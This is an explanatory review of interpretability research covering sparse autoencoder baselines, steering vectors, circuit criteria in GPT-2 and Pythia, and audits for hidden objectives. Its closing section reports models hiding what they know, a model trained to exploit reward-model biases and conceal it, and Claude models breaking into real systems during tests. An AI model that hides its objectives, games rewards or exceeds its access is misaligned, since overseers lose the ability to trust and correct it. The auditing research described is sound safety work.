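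Across two layers of Gemma and one of Llama, with three training runs per dictionary, the trained versions explained significantly more variance in all 30 comparisons. They were significantly better at probing in 21 of 30 and at editing in 20 of 30. Training therefore improves dictionaries, but a high score on one of these tests isn't enough to show that a dictionary has found a model's features. Korznikov and colleagues describe their results as a criticism of the tests, not a verdict on sparse autoencoders. They recommend training all three baselines alongside any new type of autoencoder, so that anyone claiming it finds better features would have to show that it outscores them.

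Good labels also don't reliably indicate useful entries. *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?* (2025) ranked 90 dictionaries by interpretability and by usefulness for steering. It found a rank correlation of about 0.3, so the more interpretable of two randomly chosen dictionaries was better for steering only about 65 percent of the time.

### Dictionaries for untrained models

Another baseline randomises the language model rather than the autoencoder. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained dictionaries on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion weights, and on the same models with random weights. As a control, they also replaced each word fragment fed to a trained model with random noise, drawn afresh each time the fragment appeared. They scored the labels of 100 entries from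 each dictionary in a similar way.

The trained and random models received similar scores, while the control scored much lower. A random network can't have learned any concepts, but it gives the same word the same starting activation each time, and a dictionary can detect that. One dictionary entry for a randomised model fired on "Stark" in Starkville, Tony Stark and the company Stark Raving Solutions.

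Heap and colleagues measured how many different word fragments activated each entry. Entries for random models tended to fire on one or a few fragments, at every depth. But in the trained models, entries in later layers fired on a wider range, and some of these still had accurate labels.

Commenters in the forum thread *Can somebody ELI5 how much I should update on the recent SAE* gave much the same explanation. Entries that fire on one word are the easiest to label, so the average score can be high even if no entries represent more complex concepts. The commenters also pointed out that Anthropic tried random weights on a one-layer model in 2023 and found single-word entries alongside others it could make little sense of. These points answer the claim that dictionaries for trained models are no better than those for random ones, a claim Heap and colleagues don't make. But they also imply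 that the average label score can't show whether a dictionary has found anything the model learned.

### Different runs, different entries

If a dictionary finds the features a model uses, training it again should produce much the same entries. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained pairs of dictionaries on the same data in the same order, changing only the random starting weights. They counted an entry as shared if its encoder and decoder weights both matched the same entry in the other dictionary, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7. The two dictionaries shared 42 percent of their entries for Pythia 160M and 30 percent for Llama 3 8B, where each dictionary had about 131,000 entries.

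Across nine dictionaries trained on Pythia in separate runs, about 35 percent of a dictionary's entries appeared in none of the other eight. Some of these entries had good labels. For example, one responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and its label scored 0.865 out of 1. An auditor who trains only one dictionary may therefore miss understandable entries that another run would have found. Paulo and Belrose conclude that a dictionary is a useful way to divide up activations but not a complete list of a model's features.

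In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) trained 96 TopK dictionaries on one layer of GPT-2. About 52 percent of entries were stable, meaning they reappeared in at least 95 percent of the other runs, and about 10 percent were unstable, meaning they reappeared in at most 5 percent. More training reduced the unstable share, but it levelled off at around 8 percent.

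Removing the stable entries, which reappear in other runs, made reconstruction and next-word prediction much worse, whereas removing four times as many unstable entries had little effect. The word "substring" appeared in 39 percent of labels for unstable entries and 11 percent of labels for stable ones. On a GPT-2 with random weights, the share of stable entries fell sharply, although labels could still score well. Someone who claims that a dictionary entry reflects something the model learned could therefore be required to show that the entry reappears in other runs, a test that the random model fails.

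Gerasimov and colleagues also built new dictionaries from the entries that reappeared most often, and these explained about as much variance as ordinary ones. An auditor could use such a dictionary to avoid relying on accidents of a single run. However, unstable entries fire less than half as often as stable ones on average, so selecting for stability could discard rare features that matter to an audit.

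### Shukla's test of steering vectors

Researchers can also use dictionaries to test the linear representation hypothesis. Suppose a model represents a concept as a direction, a steering vector adds that direction, and a dictionary has an entry for it. Breaking the vector down into dictionary entries should then return the concept's entry. *Behavior Is Not Representation* (Shukla, 2026) tested this prediction on 950 concepts, using four steering methods and five layers of Gemma 2 2B.

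For each of the 20 combinations of method and layer, Shukla checked whether the concept's entry was among the top 20. The success rate was at most 0.4 percent, or about four concepts in 950, and never significantly better than chance. Twenty entries chosen at random from a dictionary of 16,384 would include the right one for about one concept in 950. Across 20 combinations, luck could easily produce four in one of them.

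Some steering vectors aligned with dictionary entries, but mostly with entries for formatting and syntax. Shukla used gradient training to adjust other vectors until they produced the desired behaviour. These vectors changed behaviour most, but they were almost perpendicular to the entries for their concepts.

Shukla presents this as a falsifiable test of linearity, and the prediction failed. But the prediction also depends on the dictionary, the steering method and the procedure for breaking vectors down, so the failure doesn't show whether linearity or one of these is the problem. Philosophers call this the Duhem problem, after the physicist Pierre Duhem.

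There are reasons to suspect each part:

- **Linearity.** Some of the concepts may have no single direction.
- **The dictionary.** It may lack the entry, as most dictionaries did in the experiment with known features, or divide the concept among several entries through splitting or absorption. The data used to train it also matter. Lee, Liu and colleagues cite a case in which a feature for refusing requests, found with chat-formatted text, failed to generalise to ordinary web text.
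- **The steering method.** A vector can change behaviour without following the concept's own direction. Braun, for example, found that vectors pointing in noticeably different directions worked about equally well.
- **The breakdown procedure.** Autoencoders learn from activations, and steering vectors aren't activations. *Can sparse autoencoders be used to decompose and interpret steering vectors?* (2024) found that steering vectors are much shorter than activations and that about half of their 100 largest components along dictionary entries are negative. A standard sparse autoencoder can't return negative coefficients. If "happy" is (1, 0) and "sad" is (0, 1), a vector from sad to happy is (1, −1), but the autoencoder can report only "happy".

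The procedure doesn't always fail, however. The forum post *sae features for refusal and sycophancy steering vectors* reports that several ways of breaking down a refusal vector returned the same two entries. One of the methods had to be tuned to return exactly two, which makes the agreement weaker evidence, but it is still evidence that the procedure isn't to blame for every failure.

### Finding the faulty assumption

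Further experiments could separate these explanations by testing one assumption while leaving out the others.

| Suspect | Experiment | Result that would implicate it |
|---|---|---|
| Breakdown procedure | Build vectors from known entries, with some negative coefficients, at the length of real steering vectors | The procedure doesn't return the known entries |
| Dictionary | Find a direction for each concept from labelled texts, without using the dictionary, and confirm it by intervention | The direction works on new texts, but no entry lies close to it |
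| Steering method | Remove the confirmed direction from the steering vector and steer again | The behaviour changes almost as much as before |
| Linearity | Compare the best single direction with a circle or curve of a dimension fixed in advance | The direction fails, and the curve predicts new examples and interventions |

The test with known entries should come first, because it is easy to run and its correct answer is known. If the procedure fails that test, we can learn little about linearity from Shukla's result. The test for linearity needs the most care, since a poor search may miss a direction that exists. More than one assumption could be false, and the answer could vary between concepts.

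The forum post *finding features in transformers contrastive directions* tests steering vectors without first assuming that the dictionary is correct. It compares how three language models respond when their activations are pushed along steering vectors, dictionary entries and random directions. The hypothesis was that a model suppresses random pushes and reacts more strongly to pushes along real features. If steering vectors for male to female, or English to Mandarin, had no more effect than random directions, that would be evidence against the steering method.

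Researchers would need to decide in advance which results would count against each assumption. Lee, Liu and colleagues require anyone making a falsifiable claim about a feature to name a stable causal unit, predict what interventions on it will do, and state clear criteria for success or failure. Without such criteria, a defender of linearity could blame one failure on the dictionary and the next on the steering vector.

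### The geometric defence

Bhalla and colleagues suggest that many of the disappointing results come from treating dictionary entries as separate concepts when the model represents concepts as manifolds. If several entries tile one manifold, two training runs can tile it differently without either being wrong.

On the weekday circle, for example, one run could place three entries at angles of 0, 120 and 240 degrees, and another could place them at 60, 180 and 300. Each dictionary can rebuild every point on the circle exactly, using at most two entries. But the closest entries across the two runs are 60 degrees apart, with a cosine similarity of 0.5, so none would count as shared under Paulo and Belrose's threshold of 0.7.

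The same account would explain unreliable steering. Adding twice the entry at 120 degrees to Monday, at (1, 0), gives (0, 1.73), which is well outside the circle of radius 1. The model's activations rarely fall there, so its response may be unpredictable. Entries would also be harder to label, because one that covers parts of two manifolds may make sense only together with its neighbours.

This defence could excuse almost any bad result for sparse autoencoders if its supporters could assume a manifold wherever they needed one. To pass Lakatos's test, it has to predict something we wouldn't expect if the method had simply failed. For example, it predicts that unstable entries from different runs occupy the same region of activation space, which we wouldn't expect if the entries were only noise.

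Gerasimov and colleagues later tested the explanation that Bhalla and colleagues had proposed. The main directions spanned by the unstable entries of one run also accounted well for the unstable entries of other runs. In artificial data, they placed 20 features in a shared plane and 80 outside it. Entries for the 80 reappeared in nearly every run. The dictionaries also recovered the plane, but entries for the 20 features in it reappeared only about a quarter of the time.

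These results favour the defence over the idea that unstable entries are pure noise, but they don't show that manifolds are responsible. The 20 artificial features were ordinary directions crowded into a plane, with no curve connecting them. In GPT-2, the effective dimension of the unstable entries was about 60 percent of the layer's dimension. That is far more dimensions than a circle or a helix occupies, and different runs might share such a large region simply because activations vary most there. Gerasimov and colleagues accept that their mechanism may not explain every unstable entry.

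Other findings are harder to reconcile with this defence. If manifolds cause instability, we might expect unstable entries to concern dates, ages or colours, but their labels more often mention substrings, capital letters and punctuation. A few of these surface properties may lie on curves, as the character count in Claude does, but nobody has shown this for most of them. Instability also depends heavily on the type of autoencoder. On the same layer of GPT-2, with about 60 entries active, roughly 10 percent of TopK entries were unstable, compared with 0.3 percent of entries in an older type, which also explained less of the variance. The activations were the same in both cases, so their shape alone can't explain the difference.

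Manifolds cannot explain why three types of autoencoder failed to recover the known features in the experiment by Korznikov and colleagues, because each of those features was a single direction. At least some autoencoder failures must therefore come from the method itself.

A stricter test of the defence would group the entries that tile a manifold and steer with the whole group. If the defence is right, this should work better than steering with one entry or with a random group of the same size. Wurgaft and colleagues found that curved paths worked better than straight ones, which makes this result plausible, but they fitted the curves to average activations rather than building them from dictionary entries.

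Researchers could also run Bhalla and colleagues' search for manifolds on the frozen dictionaries. If it found temperature and colour there just as easily, the groups would still give some information about the shape of the activations, but they would not be evidence that the dictionary had learned to represent manifolds through training.

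## From separate modules to overlapping circuits

Linearity and monosemanticity are claims about what a network represents, while modularity is a claim about how it computes. Its strong form is that a network's weights divide it into groups of neurons with separate jobs. Researchers have tested this directly on the weights. Many have since turned to the weaker claim that each behaviour has its own circuit, a subset of the network's parts and connections that carries it out.

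### Cutting a network into groups

In *Clusterability in Neural Networks*, Filan, Casper and colleagues (2021) treated a network as a graph. Each neuron is a node, and the strength of the edge between two neurons is the size of the weight connecting them, ignoring its sign. A good division into groups leaves most of the strength inside the groups. They scored divisions with the normalised cut, or n-cut:

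n-cut = W(X₁)/vol(X₁) + W(X₂)/vol(X₂) + … + W(X_k)/vol(X_k)

Here W(X) is the total strength of the edges that leave group X. We compute vol(X) by adding up the strengths of all the edges at each neuron in the group, so an edge inside the group counts twice.

Suppose three edges connect neurons A, B, C and D. AB and CD have strength 10, and BC has strength 1. If we group A with B and C with D, only BC crosses between the groups. Each group has a volume of 10 + 11 = 21, so the n-cut is 1/21 + 1/21, or about 0.095. If we group A with C and B with D, every edge crosses. The volumes are still 21, so the n-cut is 21/21 + 21/21 = 2, the highest possible score for two groups. Dividing the n-cut by the number of groups gives the average share of a group's edge strength that crosses its boundary, which is about 5 percent for the first grouping and 100 percent for the second.

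Finding the best division of a large network would take too long, so Filan and colleagues used an algorithm called spectral clustering to find a good one, usually with 12 groups. Because any uneven set of weights can produce some clustering by luck, they compared each network with 50 copies whose weights they had shuffled within each layer.

Simple image classifiers usually had a lower n-cut than nearly all their shuffled copies, unless training had penalised large weights. The same was true of several large networks trained on the ImageNet photo collection. Results were mixed for small convolutional networks, a type designed for images. Many of the networks had been pruned, which removed 90 percent of their weights. The pattern of removed weights might have been enough to create the groups, so *Pruned Neural Networks are Surprisingly Modular* (2020) also shuffled only the remaining weights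 and left the gaps in place. The trained networks were still more clusterable than these copies.

The difference is reliable but small. In one experiment with ten groups, pruned networks trained to recognise handwritten digits had an average n-cut of 6.69, while their shuffled copies averaged 7.42 with a standard deviation of 0.03. The trained networks are therefore more than 20 standard deviations below the shuffled ones, yet about 67 percent of a group's edge strength crosses its boundary, compared with 74 percent after shuffling. A network made of separate modules would have an n-cut close to zero. These results refute the strong claim that these networks consist of separate modules, but support the much weaker claim that their trained weights are more clustered than expected by chance.

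### Whether the groups have separate jobs

A group of strongly connected neurons does not necessarily perform a distinct function. To study this, Filan and colleagues designed a task that seemed to require separate processing. Each image showed two digits side by side, and the network had to give the last digit of their sum. In the comparison task, both halves showed the same digit, and the network only had to name it. The researchers expected the addition task to produce more clustered networks. Networks trained on addition were more clustered relative to shuffled versions of themselves, but their n-cuts, which are lower when a network is more clustered, were no lower than those of the comparison networks.

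Hod, Filan and colleagues (2021), in *Quantifying Local Specialization in Deep Neural Networks*, tested the groups' functions more directly. They removed one group's neurons from one layer and compared the loss of accuracy with the loss from removing each of 19 random groups of the same size from that layer. Unusually many of the real groups were very important, but in many networks the typical group was no more important than a random one.

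If a group of neurons specialised in recognising cats, removing it should reduce accuracy on cats far more than on trucks. Hod and colleagues found almost no such pattern, and the real groups were often less specific to a class than random ones. However, a single artificial image could usually excite the neurons of a real group more strongly than those of a random group, which suggests that the neurons in a real group respond to related features of the input. Their method can't identify what a group does, and they recommend it only for choosing groups to study further.

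The groups also depend on how a researcher defines similarity. *Clustering units in neural networks* (2022) reports that upstream measures of similarity, which concern the information that reaches a unit, consistently give different modules from downstream measures, which concern how the rest of the network uses its output. A researcher who finds no module for a job under one definition can therefore try another.

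### A circuit for one task

A circuit claim covers one behaviour at a time. The circuits for two behaviours may share most of their parts, so the weights don't have to divide into groups. In the best-known example, *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) reports a circuit in GPT-2 small for indirect object identification, the task with Juana and Kristi described earlier. Given "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", the model should continue with "Mary".

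"Interpretability in the Wild" describes a circuit that GPT-2 small uses to complete sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store ..." with "Mary". The circuit contains 26 of the model's 144 attention heads. Some heads detect that "John" has appeared twice, others use this to steer attention away from "John", and a third group, the name movers, copies the remaining name to the output. The circuit also includes induction heads, which researchers already knew for continuing repeated sequences, so that after "A B … A" the model predicts "B". In this circuit, their output instead helps to mark the position of the repeated name. Part of a circuit can therefore do different jobs in different tasks, unlike a separate module.

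Wang and colleagues proposed three criteria for a circuit. They measured performance as the logit of the right name minus the logit of the wrong one. F(M) is the average of this difference for the whole model M. F(C) is the average for the circuit C when the output of every head outside it is replaced with that head's average output on similar sentences with three unrelated names.

**Faithfulness** requires |F(M) − F(C)| to be small. The model's average was 3.56 and the difference was 0.46, so the circuit achieved 87 percent of the model's performance. This criterion alone is too easy to meet, since a simpler circuit that left out two of the seven types of head was about equally faithful.

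**Completeness** requires the circuit C and the model M to have similar scores F after the same parts are removed from both. For every subset K of the circuit, |F(C without K) − F(M without K)| should be small. Suppose a model contains two identical copies of a mechanism, and either copy alone produces a score of 3. A circuit containing only the first copy is perfectly faithful. But if we remove that copy from both, the circuit scores 0 and the model still scores 3, so the circuit is incomplete.

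**Minimality** requires every part to matter under some condition. For each part v, there must be some set K of other parts such that, once K is removed, also removing v changes the circuit's score substantially. In the example, a circuit with both copies is minimal. Removing a part of the first copy has no effect while the second copy is intact, but it reduces the score from 3 to 0 once the second copy is removed.

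The circuit in GPT-2 passed some of these tests. Every head changed the score by at least 1 percent of the model's performance for some choice of K, but this is a low bar, because Wang and colleagues could look for a favourable K for each head. The circuit's 26 heads have about 67 million possible subsets, so they could test completeness only on samples. Random subsets and whole types of head gave small differences. But the circuit was incomplete by their strictest test, a search for the worst subsets, where the differences reached 3.09, or 87 percent of the model's original score.

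The circuit did lead to a successful prediction. Because it relies on detecting a repeated name, repeating the other name too should confuse the model. When Wang and colleagues added a sentence such as "Mary had a good day", the model preferred the wrong name 23 percent of the time, up from 0.7 percent. When they instead added a third mention of "John", the rate was only 0.4 percent. They concede that someone could have thought of this trick without knowing about the circuit, but the prediction could still have failed.

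### Backup components

To find out what the name movers did, Wang and colleagues removed them all at once. They expected the model to fail the task, but its score fell by only 5 percent. Other heads, which they called backup name movers, had taken over much of the copying. The researchers suspected that the model learned to do this because it was trained with dropout, which randomly switches off parts of a network.

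*The Hydra Effect* (2023) describes the same compensation in factual recall, where removing one attention layer made another increase its effect. *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024) also found it on ordinary training text, though it was imperfect and noisy. A component can therefore matter in the intact model even if removing it has little effect. An auditor who removes a suspicious component and sees no change in behaviour can't conclude that it was harmless.

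Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, argue that much of this compensation doesn't switch on after the removal, because the compensating parts were already opposing the removed one. They asked four language models whether statements were true, and identified one or two neurons in each that carried more than half of the effect on the answer. They then varied those neurons by degrees, using the scale

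λ = 2(m − v) / Δ.

Suppose a neuron has the value 3 on a true statement and 1 on the matching false one. The midpoint m is 2, and the change Δ from true to false is −2. If a researcher sets the neuron to the value v, then v = 3 gives λ = 1, its normal state on the true statement, and v = 1 gives λ = −1, its normal state on the false one. Setting the neuron to zero, a common way to "remove" it, gives λ = −2, which pushes it past its value for the false statement. If its normal values had been 3 and 2.8, setting it to zero would have given λ = −29.

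Ahmad and colleagues found that a later component's contribution to the right answer was roughly linear in λ, given by own + γλ, where own and γ are constants for that component. With own = 1 and γ = −2, for example, the contribution is −1 in the intact model (λ = 1), +1 at λ = 0 and +3 at λ = −1. The component follows the same rule throughout, though the increase can look like compensation. Of the 81 components they selected for their readable effect on words about truth, 68 had a slope reliably different from zero, and 52 of these opposed the earlier component, as in this example. Lines fitted to three values of λ predicted the contributions at new values with an R² between 0.65 and 0.91.

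This account improves on the claim that "models repair themselves" because researchers can test it before removing anything. It also links the size of γ to the weights, with rank correlations between 0.55 and 0.82 in the four models. But the main evidence comes from one true-or-false task, measured at a single word. In the indirect-object circuit, the rule fit only seven of the ten heads that the intervention could reach, so some of the backup there may need another explanation.

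### Statistical tests of six circuits

Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2024), in *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs*, turned similar criteria into statistical tests and applied them to six published circuits. Two came from networks that researchers had programmed by hand, so the correct circuit was known. The others came from trained models:

- induction, as described above;
- completing the next variable name in the documentation of a Python function;
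- indirect object identification;
- "greater than", in which the model completes a phrase such as "from the year 1973 to the year 19" with a later year.

In the equivalence test, the circuit and the full model should each do better than the other on about half of the inputs. The independence test removes the circuit and checks whether the performance of the remaining model is still statistically related to that of the full model. The two should be unrelated if the circuit contained everything relevant. The minimality test compares each connection in the circuit with connections from a randomly added path, which presumably do nothing useful.

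| Circuit | Equivalence | Independence | Minimality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two hand-programmed circuits | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| Induction | Fail | Pass | Pass |
| Python documentation | Fail | Fail | Pass |
| Indirect object | Fail | Fail | Fail |
| Greater than | Fail | Fail | Fail |

Neither circuit from GPT-2 passed any of these tests. The induction and documentation circuits, which did better, came from much smaller models. Passing a test means only that the data didn't contradict the ideal. Shi and colleagues did not measure how often the equivalence and independence tests would miss a real fault.

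In easier tests against random circuits, the indirect-object and greater-than circuits were significantly more faithful than random circuits containing 90 percent of the model, so they are far from arbitrary. But about half of the connections in the greater-than circuit, and a fifth of those in the indirect-object circuit, could be removed without making the circuit much less faithful. There is good evidence that these circuits matter for their tasks, but not for the stronger claim that each one is the whole mechanism and nothing else.

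### Many circuits for one behaviour

A circuit that passes every test may not be the only one that does. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, trained a network small enough to search exhaustively. It had two hidden layers of three neurons each and computed "exclusive or", which is true when exactly one of two inputs is true. One way to compute this is to check that at least one input is true and that they are not both true. Another is to check whether only the first input is true or only the second is.

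Researchers found 85 circuits that each did the task perfectly on their own. When they assigned a logical operation to each neuron in a circuit, an average of about 536 different assignments fit, for a total of more than 45,000 explanations. They also started from two proposed algorithms and looked for groups of neurons that could stand for each algorithm's steps. Both algorithms passed every swap test, with a combined total of 159 perfect mappings. The theorem on unrestricted mappings relies on arbitrary functions to reach a similar result, but here each step was mapped to particular neurons.

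As the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of circuit explanations rose from 38 to 910,000. Training a network on several logical tasks at once reduced the number, at least up to four tasks. Language models learn many tasks, so there is some reason to hope they are less ambiguous, but Méloux and colleagues think that anyone who expects the problem to disappear at scale has to demonstrate it. Keeping only the smallest circuits still left more than one explanation.

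They also consider the reply that uniqueness doesn't matter, because an explanation is good enough if it predicts and controls the network's behaviour. This seems right for someone who wants to steer a model on familiar inputs. It is less helpful when two explanations agree on every tested input but disagree about an untested one.

Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, found the same kind of ambiguity in GPT-2. They searched for a set of connections that could identify indirect objects with every other connection set to zero, then searched again with a penalty for reusing connections from the first set. One set had 1,158 connections and the other 1,289. With either set, GPT-2 always rated the right name as more likely than the wrong one, yet the sets shared only 96 connections, or 4.1 percent of the connections found in either set. In another search, they found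 a set of only three connections, and they could exclude any one of the three and still find a good set.

Chen and colleagues conclude that several mechanisms coexist in normal operation, but their experiments don't establish this, because they set about 96 percent of the model's connections to zero, which never happens in the intact model. The second set of connections works perfectly by itself, and more than nine tenths of it lies outside the first set. Yet when the model ran on all the connections outside the first set, its output favored the right name only 46 percent of the time. Either the few connections the two sets share are essential to the second, or the other connections outside the first set interfere with it. In both cases, how a set of connections behaves alone is a poor guide to how it behaves when other connections are active.

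GPT-2 has about 32,500 connections of this kind, so the search can choose 1,158 of them in roughly 2^7,200 ways. With so many candidates, it might also construct a solution that the intact model doesn't use. Running the same search on a GPT-2 with random weights would help measure this risk, as random baselines do for dictionaries.

Researchers can also get different circuits without trying to. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (Makou, Niu and colleagues, 2026) extracted 75 circuits from five Pythia models for a simple copying task, varying only how common the copied words were in the training data. Circuits for rare words were larger and contained different connections, but this doesn't necessarily mean that the models copy rare words by a separate method. Connections found with one group of words also worked for the others, and in all but the smallest model, a core shared by most groups recovered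 at least 99 percent of the circuits' performance. Repeating the extraction with equally common words also produced different circuits.

To check that their method could detect a real difference, they trained small models to copy a word after one cue and recall a memorised answer after another. Removing components had confirmed that the models used different ones for copying and recall, and the method found this difference. Their conclusion about copying is therefore more convincing than a failure to find specialisation without this check, though it doesn't cover differences within a component.

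The shared core in Pythia seems to conflict with the nearly separate circuits in GPT-2, but the searches differed. Makou and colleagues repeated one procedure that tends to keep the same strong connections, while Chen and colleagues penalised any reuse of connections. A connection that keeps appearing in circuits may be essential, or the procedure may just tend to select connections of that kind.

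### What "there is a circuit" rules out

The claim that a behaviour has a circuit rules out nothing if a researcher can choose the circuit's size, the permitted error and the task after seeing the results. The whole network counts as a circuit with no error, and an empty circuit qualifies if the permitted error is large enough. For anything in between, the researcher can narrow the task to the inputs on which the circuit works.

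*Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) describes the usual procedure. Researchers rank a model's connections by importance and keep the smallest number of top-ranked ones that reaches a target, generally at least 80 percent faithfulness on held-out examples. The 87 percent circuit in GPT-2 meets this target but would fail one of 90 percent, so its success depends on an arbitrary threshold. The procedure also relies on each task having a single mechanism. If a model uses one mechanism for 80 percent of the sentences and another for the rest, a circuit containing only the first could reach the target, though an auditor would also want to know about the second.

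Researchers can also choose how to score a circuit. Some keep only the connections they selected, while others keep every outgoing connection of any component that has a selected one. Makou and colleagues found that the second method can raise a circuit's accuracy by as much as 85 percentage points.

One testable claim would be that keeping at most 2 percent of GPT-2's connections, and replacing the others by a stated method, recovers at least 90 percent of the score on sentences with new names and wording. The claim would be stronger if it also required that no search of the same kind could do as well on an untrained model. It would also have to name the model. GPT-2 and Pythia both identify indirect objects, but when Sun and Toneva applied their test for shared algorithms, models from the same family scored 0.73 and 0.92 on average, while pairs from different families scored 0.13.

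### Thresholds fixed in advance

Some researchers have tried to remove this freedom by setting thresholds in advance. *Polymorphism Is Rotation*, the May 2026 paper mentioned earlier, applies four thresholds to a description of a small transformer that had learned to check whether brackets match. The author built the description from the transformer's weights.

| What the test compares | Threshold | Result |
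|---|---|---|
| The network's predictions with those of the described algorithm | Divergence below 0.0001 | Missed, at 1.74 times the limit |
| The network's weights with the described weights | Squared error below 0.001 | Passed by construction |
| Predicted and measured effects of replacing a component's activation | Correlation above 0.99 | Passed by construction |
| Predicted and measured effects of removing a component | Correlation above 0.99 | Passed by construction |

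The first result shows the value of the approach, because the description failed by a stated amount. The three passes are much less informative, as the paper points out. A description copied from the weights is bound to match them. The causal tests first estimated effects from the slope of the network's error. On three of five networks, these estimates were negatively correlated with the measured effects. The author then switched to a method whose predictions equal the measured effects, apart from rounding, by a mathematical identity.

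The thresholds therefore stayed the same, but the tests became impossible to fail. The author declared the change, as Popper would require, and added a test that could fail, which applied the description to networks trained from other random starting points. The correlations there were only 0.52 to 0.69. Setting a threshold in advance is useful only if the researcher also fixes how to calculate the score and can name a result that would miss the threshold.

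### Decomposing the weights

Another remedy is to look for modules that don't consist of separate neurons or connections. Weight decomposition writes a network's weights as a sum of simpler pieces, chosen so that only a few pieces matter for any one input. Suppose a layer with two inputs and two outputs has the weights

[3 1; 1 3] = [2 2; 2 2] + [1 −1; −1 1],

where a semicolon separates the rows. On the input (1, 1), the first piece gives (4, 4) and the second gives (0, 0). On the input (1, −1), the first gives (0, 0) and the second gives (2, −2). If these are the only kinds of input, the layer has two cleanly separate jobs, although both jobs use all four weights. Clustering the neurons would miss this.

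Any matrix can be written as a sum of other matrices in infinitely many ways, so the claim that weights decompose has no content by itself. For example, the weights [3 1; 1 3] can be written as [3 0; 0 3] + [0 1; 1 0], but then both pieces are active on every nonzero input. The claim becomes testable when a researcher limits how many pieces may be active at once and then removes the supposedly inactive ones on new inputs. If the output changes by more than a stated tolerance, the decomposition is wrong.

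### Models built to be modular

A developer could also train a model to have the structure researchers are looking for. In one of two attempts at this, Filan and colleagues added a training penalty that favours a low n-cut. With pruning, the penalty reduced the average n-cut of small digit classifiers from 7.11 to 5.51, but test accuracy fell from 93.4 to 89.6 percent. Without pruning, accuracy stayed about the same and the n-cut fell from 10.02 to 8.93, but the networks were still less clustered than shuffled copies of themselves, which averaged 8.14.

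The other way was to start training with stronger weights within randomly assigned groups of neurons than between them. This made simple networks more clusterable without reducing accuracy, but it had much less effect on the clusterability of convolutional networks.

In 2025, OpenAI researchers trained small language models in which nearly all the weights were zero. With so few connections, they could trace compact circuits for simple tasks in Python code, such as closing a quotation with the matching quotation mark. In *Enhancing AI Interpretability through Localised Architectures*, Seet, Bozenhard and Osterman (2026) go further by proposing hardware whose parts do more work individually and exchange less information, so that a model running on it would have to keep its computations local. They argue by analogy with simpler kinds of machine learning, such as decision trees, rather than from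 an experiment. They cite one training method that penalises long connections and made networks more modular with little loss of performance, though only on small tasks. They doubt that companies would give up performance for interpretability alone, and hope that lower energy use might persuade them.

A circuit in a model built this way shows that the task can be done with few, separate parts, but not that an ordinary model does it that way. GPT-2 and Pythia seem to identify indirect objects differently although nobody trained either to be modular, and the networks trained on And-Or and And-Or-And computed identical answers in different ways. A penalty on connections is another reason to expect a different solution. The circuit is also weaker evidence for the modularity hypothesis than the same circuit in an ordinary model would be, because training was designed to produce it.

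A finding from a sparse model can supply a hypothesis about an ordinary one. If the sparse model closes quotations by storing which mark opened them, a researcher can look for that variable in an ordinary model, change it, and predict which mark the model will write. If the predictions hold on new kinds of text, and the same procedure fails on a model with random weights, the results would be evidence about the ordinary model. Until someone runs these tests, the finding applies only to the sparse model.

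The question of transfer doesn't arise if people will use the modular model itself. An auditor could then test claims about its modules directly, but would still need to examine the weak connections between them. In the four-neuron graph, the edge between B and C is a tenth as strong as the others and hardly affects the n-cut. But the signal sent along an edge is the edge's weight multiplied by the sending neuron's activation. If B's activation is usually 1 but reaches 50 on some rare input, it sends C five times the signal that D would send at an activation of 1.

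## Searching a model for a hidden objective

An audit can conclude that a model contains something or that it doesn't, and the first conclusion can rest on one well-supported finding. *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models* (2025) describes a model that refuses to admit it knows a user's gender, even as its activations carry strong signals for "female". Accepting this result requires at most the weak linear representation hypothesis, because one readable feature is enough.

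Researchers can also check a presence claim in other ways, such as by inspecting the training data. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in Russian. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) examined this with a tool made from two copies of the model. One copy describes an activation in words, and the other tries to rebuild the activation from the description. The descriptions suggested that the model had become fixated on the idea that the user's first language was Russian. This led the researchers to faulty training data, in which someone had translated the prompts into English but left the responses in other languages. The tool's descriptions often get details wrong, but in this case the training data supported them.

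Showing that a model has no hidden objective requires much stronger assumptions than showing that it has one. Suppose an auditor reads the label of every entry in a dictionary and finds nothing dangerous. To declare the model safe, the auditor must assume that it would represent any hidden objective as a direction, which is the strong linearity that Smith doubted. The auditor must also assume that each entry has a single meaning, since a harmless label could otherwise cover a dangerous second use, and that the dictionary is nearly complete. If any of these assumptions is false, the model could have an objective that the dictionary doesn't show.

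The claim that a model has no hidden objective is scientific by Popper's standard, because finding one would refute it. But an auditor wants support for the claim, and a search that finds nothing provides support only if it would probably have found a hidden objective had there been one. That depends partly on where the auditor looks. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a search of roughly 141,000 transcripts for cases in which Claude models had broken into real systems during tests. The search found three cases, but it had missed a set of transcripts in which the model also had internet access, and these contained a fourth. Anthropic then scanned about 481 million transcripts, found the same four cases again, and found no others as serious. The second claim of absence is better supported because the scan covered more transcripts and could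 be checked against known cases. However, all four cases came from tests built by one company, so finding them again reveals little about how well the scan detects other kinds of incident.

### An objective planted with invented research

In March 2025, Marks and colleagues reported a blind audit of a model in which they had planted a hidden objective. The model, a version of Claude 3.5 Haiku, was trained to do whatever it believed would score highly with a reward model, a program that grades answers during training.

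According to Fraser-Taliente and colleagues, the model was first trained on synthetic documents about a fictitious Oxford study, which listed 52 biases supposedly shared by all reward models. Some were harmless, such as a preference for recipes with chocolate, and others were dangerous, such as an aversion to telling people to see a doctor. Further training taught the model to act on 47 of these biases and to hide that it was doing so.

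*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of the four teams of human auditors found the objective. The result shows that people can find a planted objective without knowing it in advance. But four teams examining one model can't establish how often a method works, and the auditors can't repeat the exercise once they know the answer.

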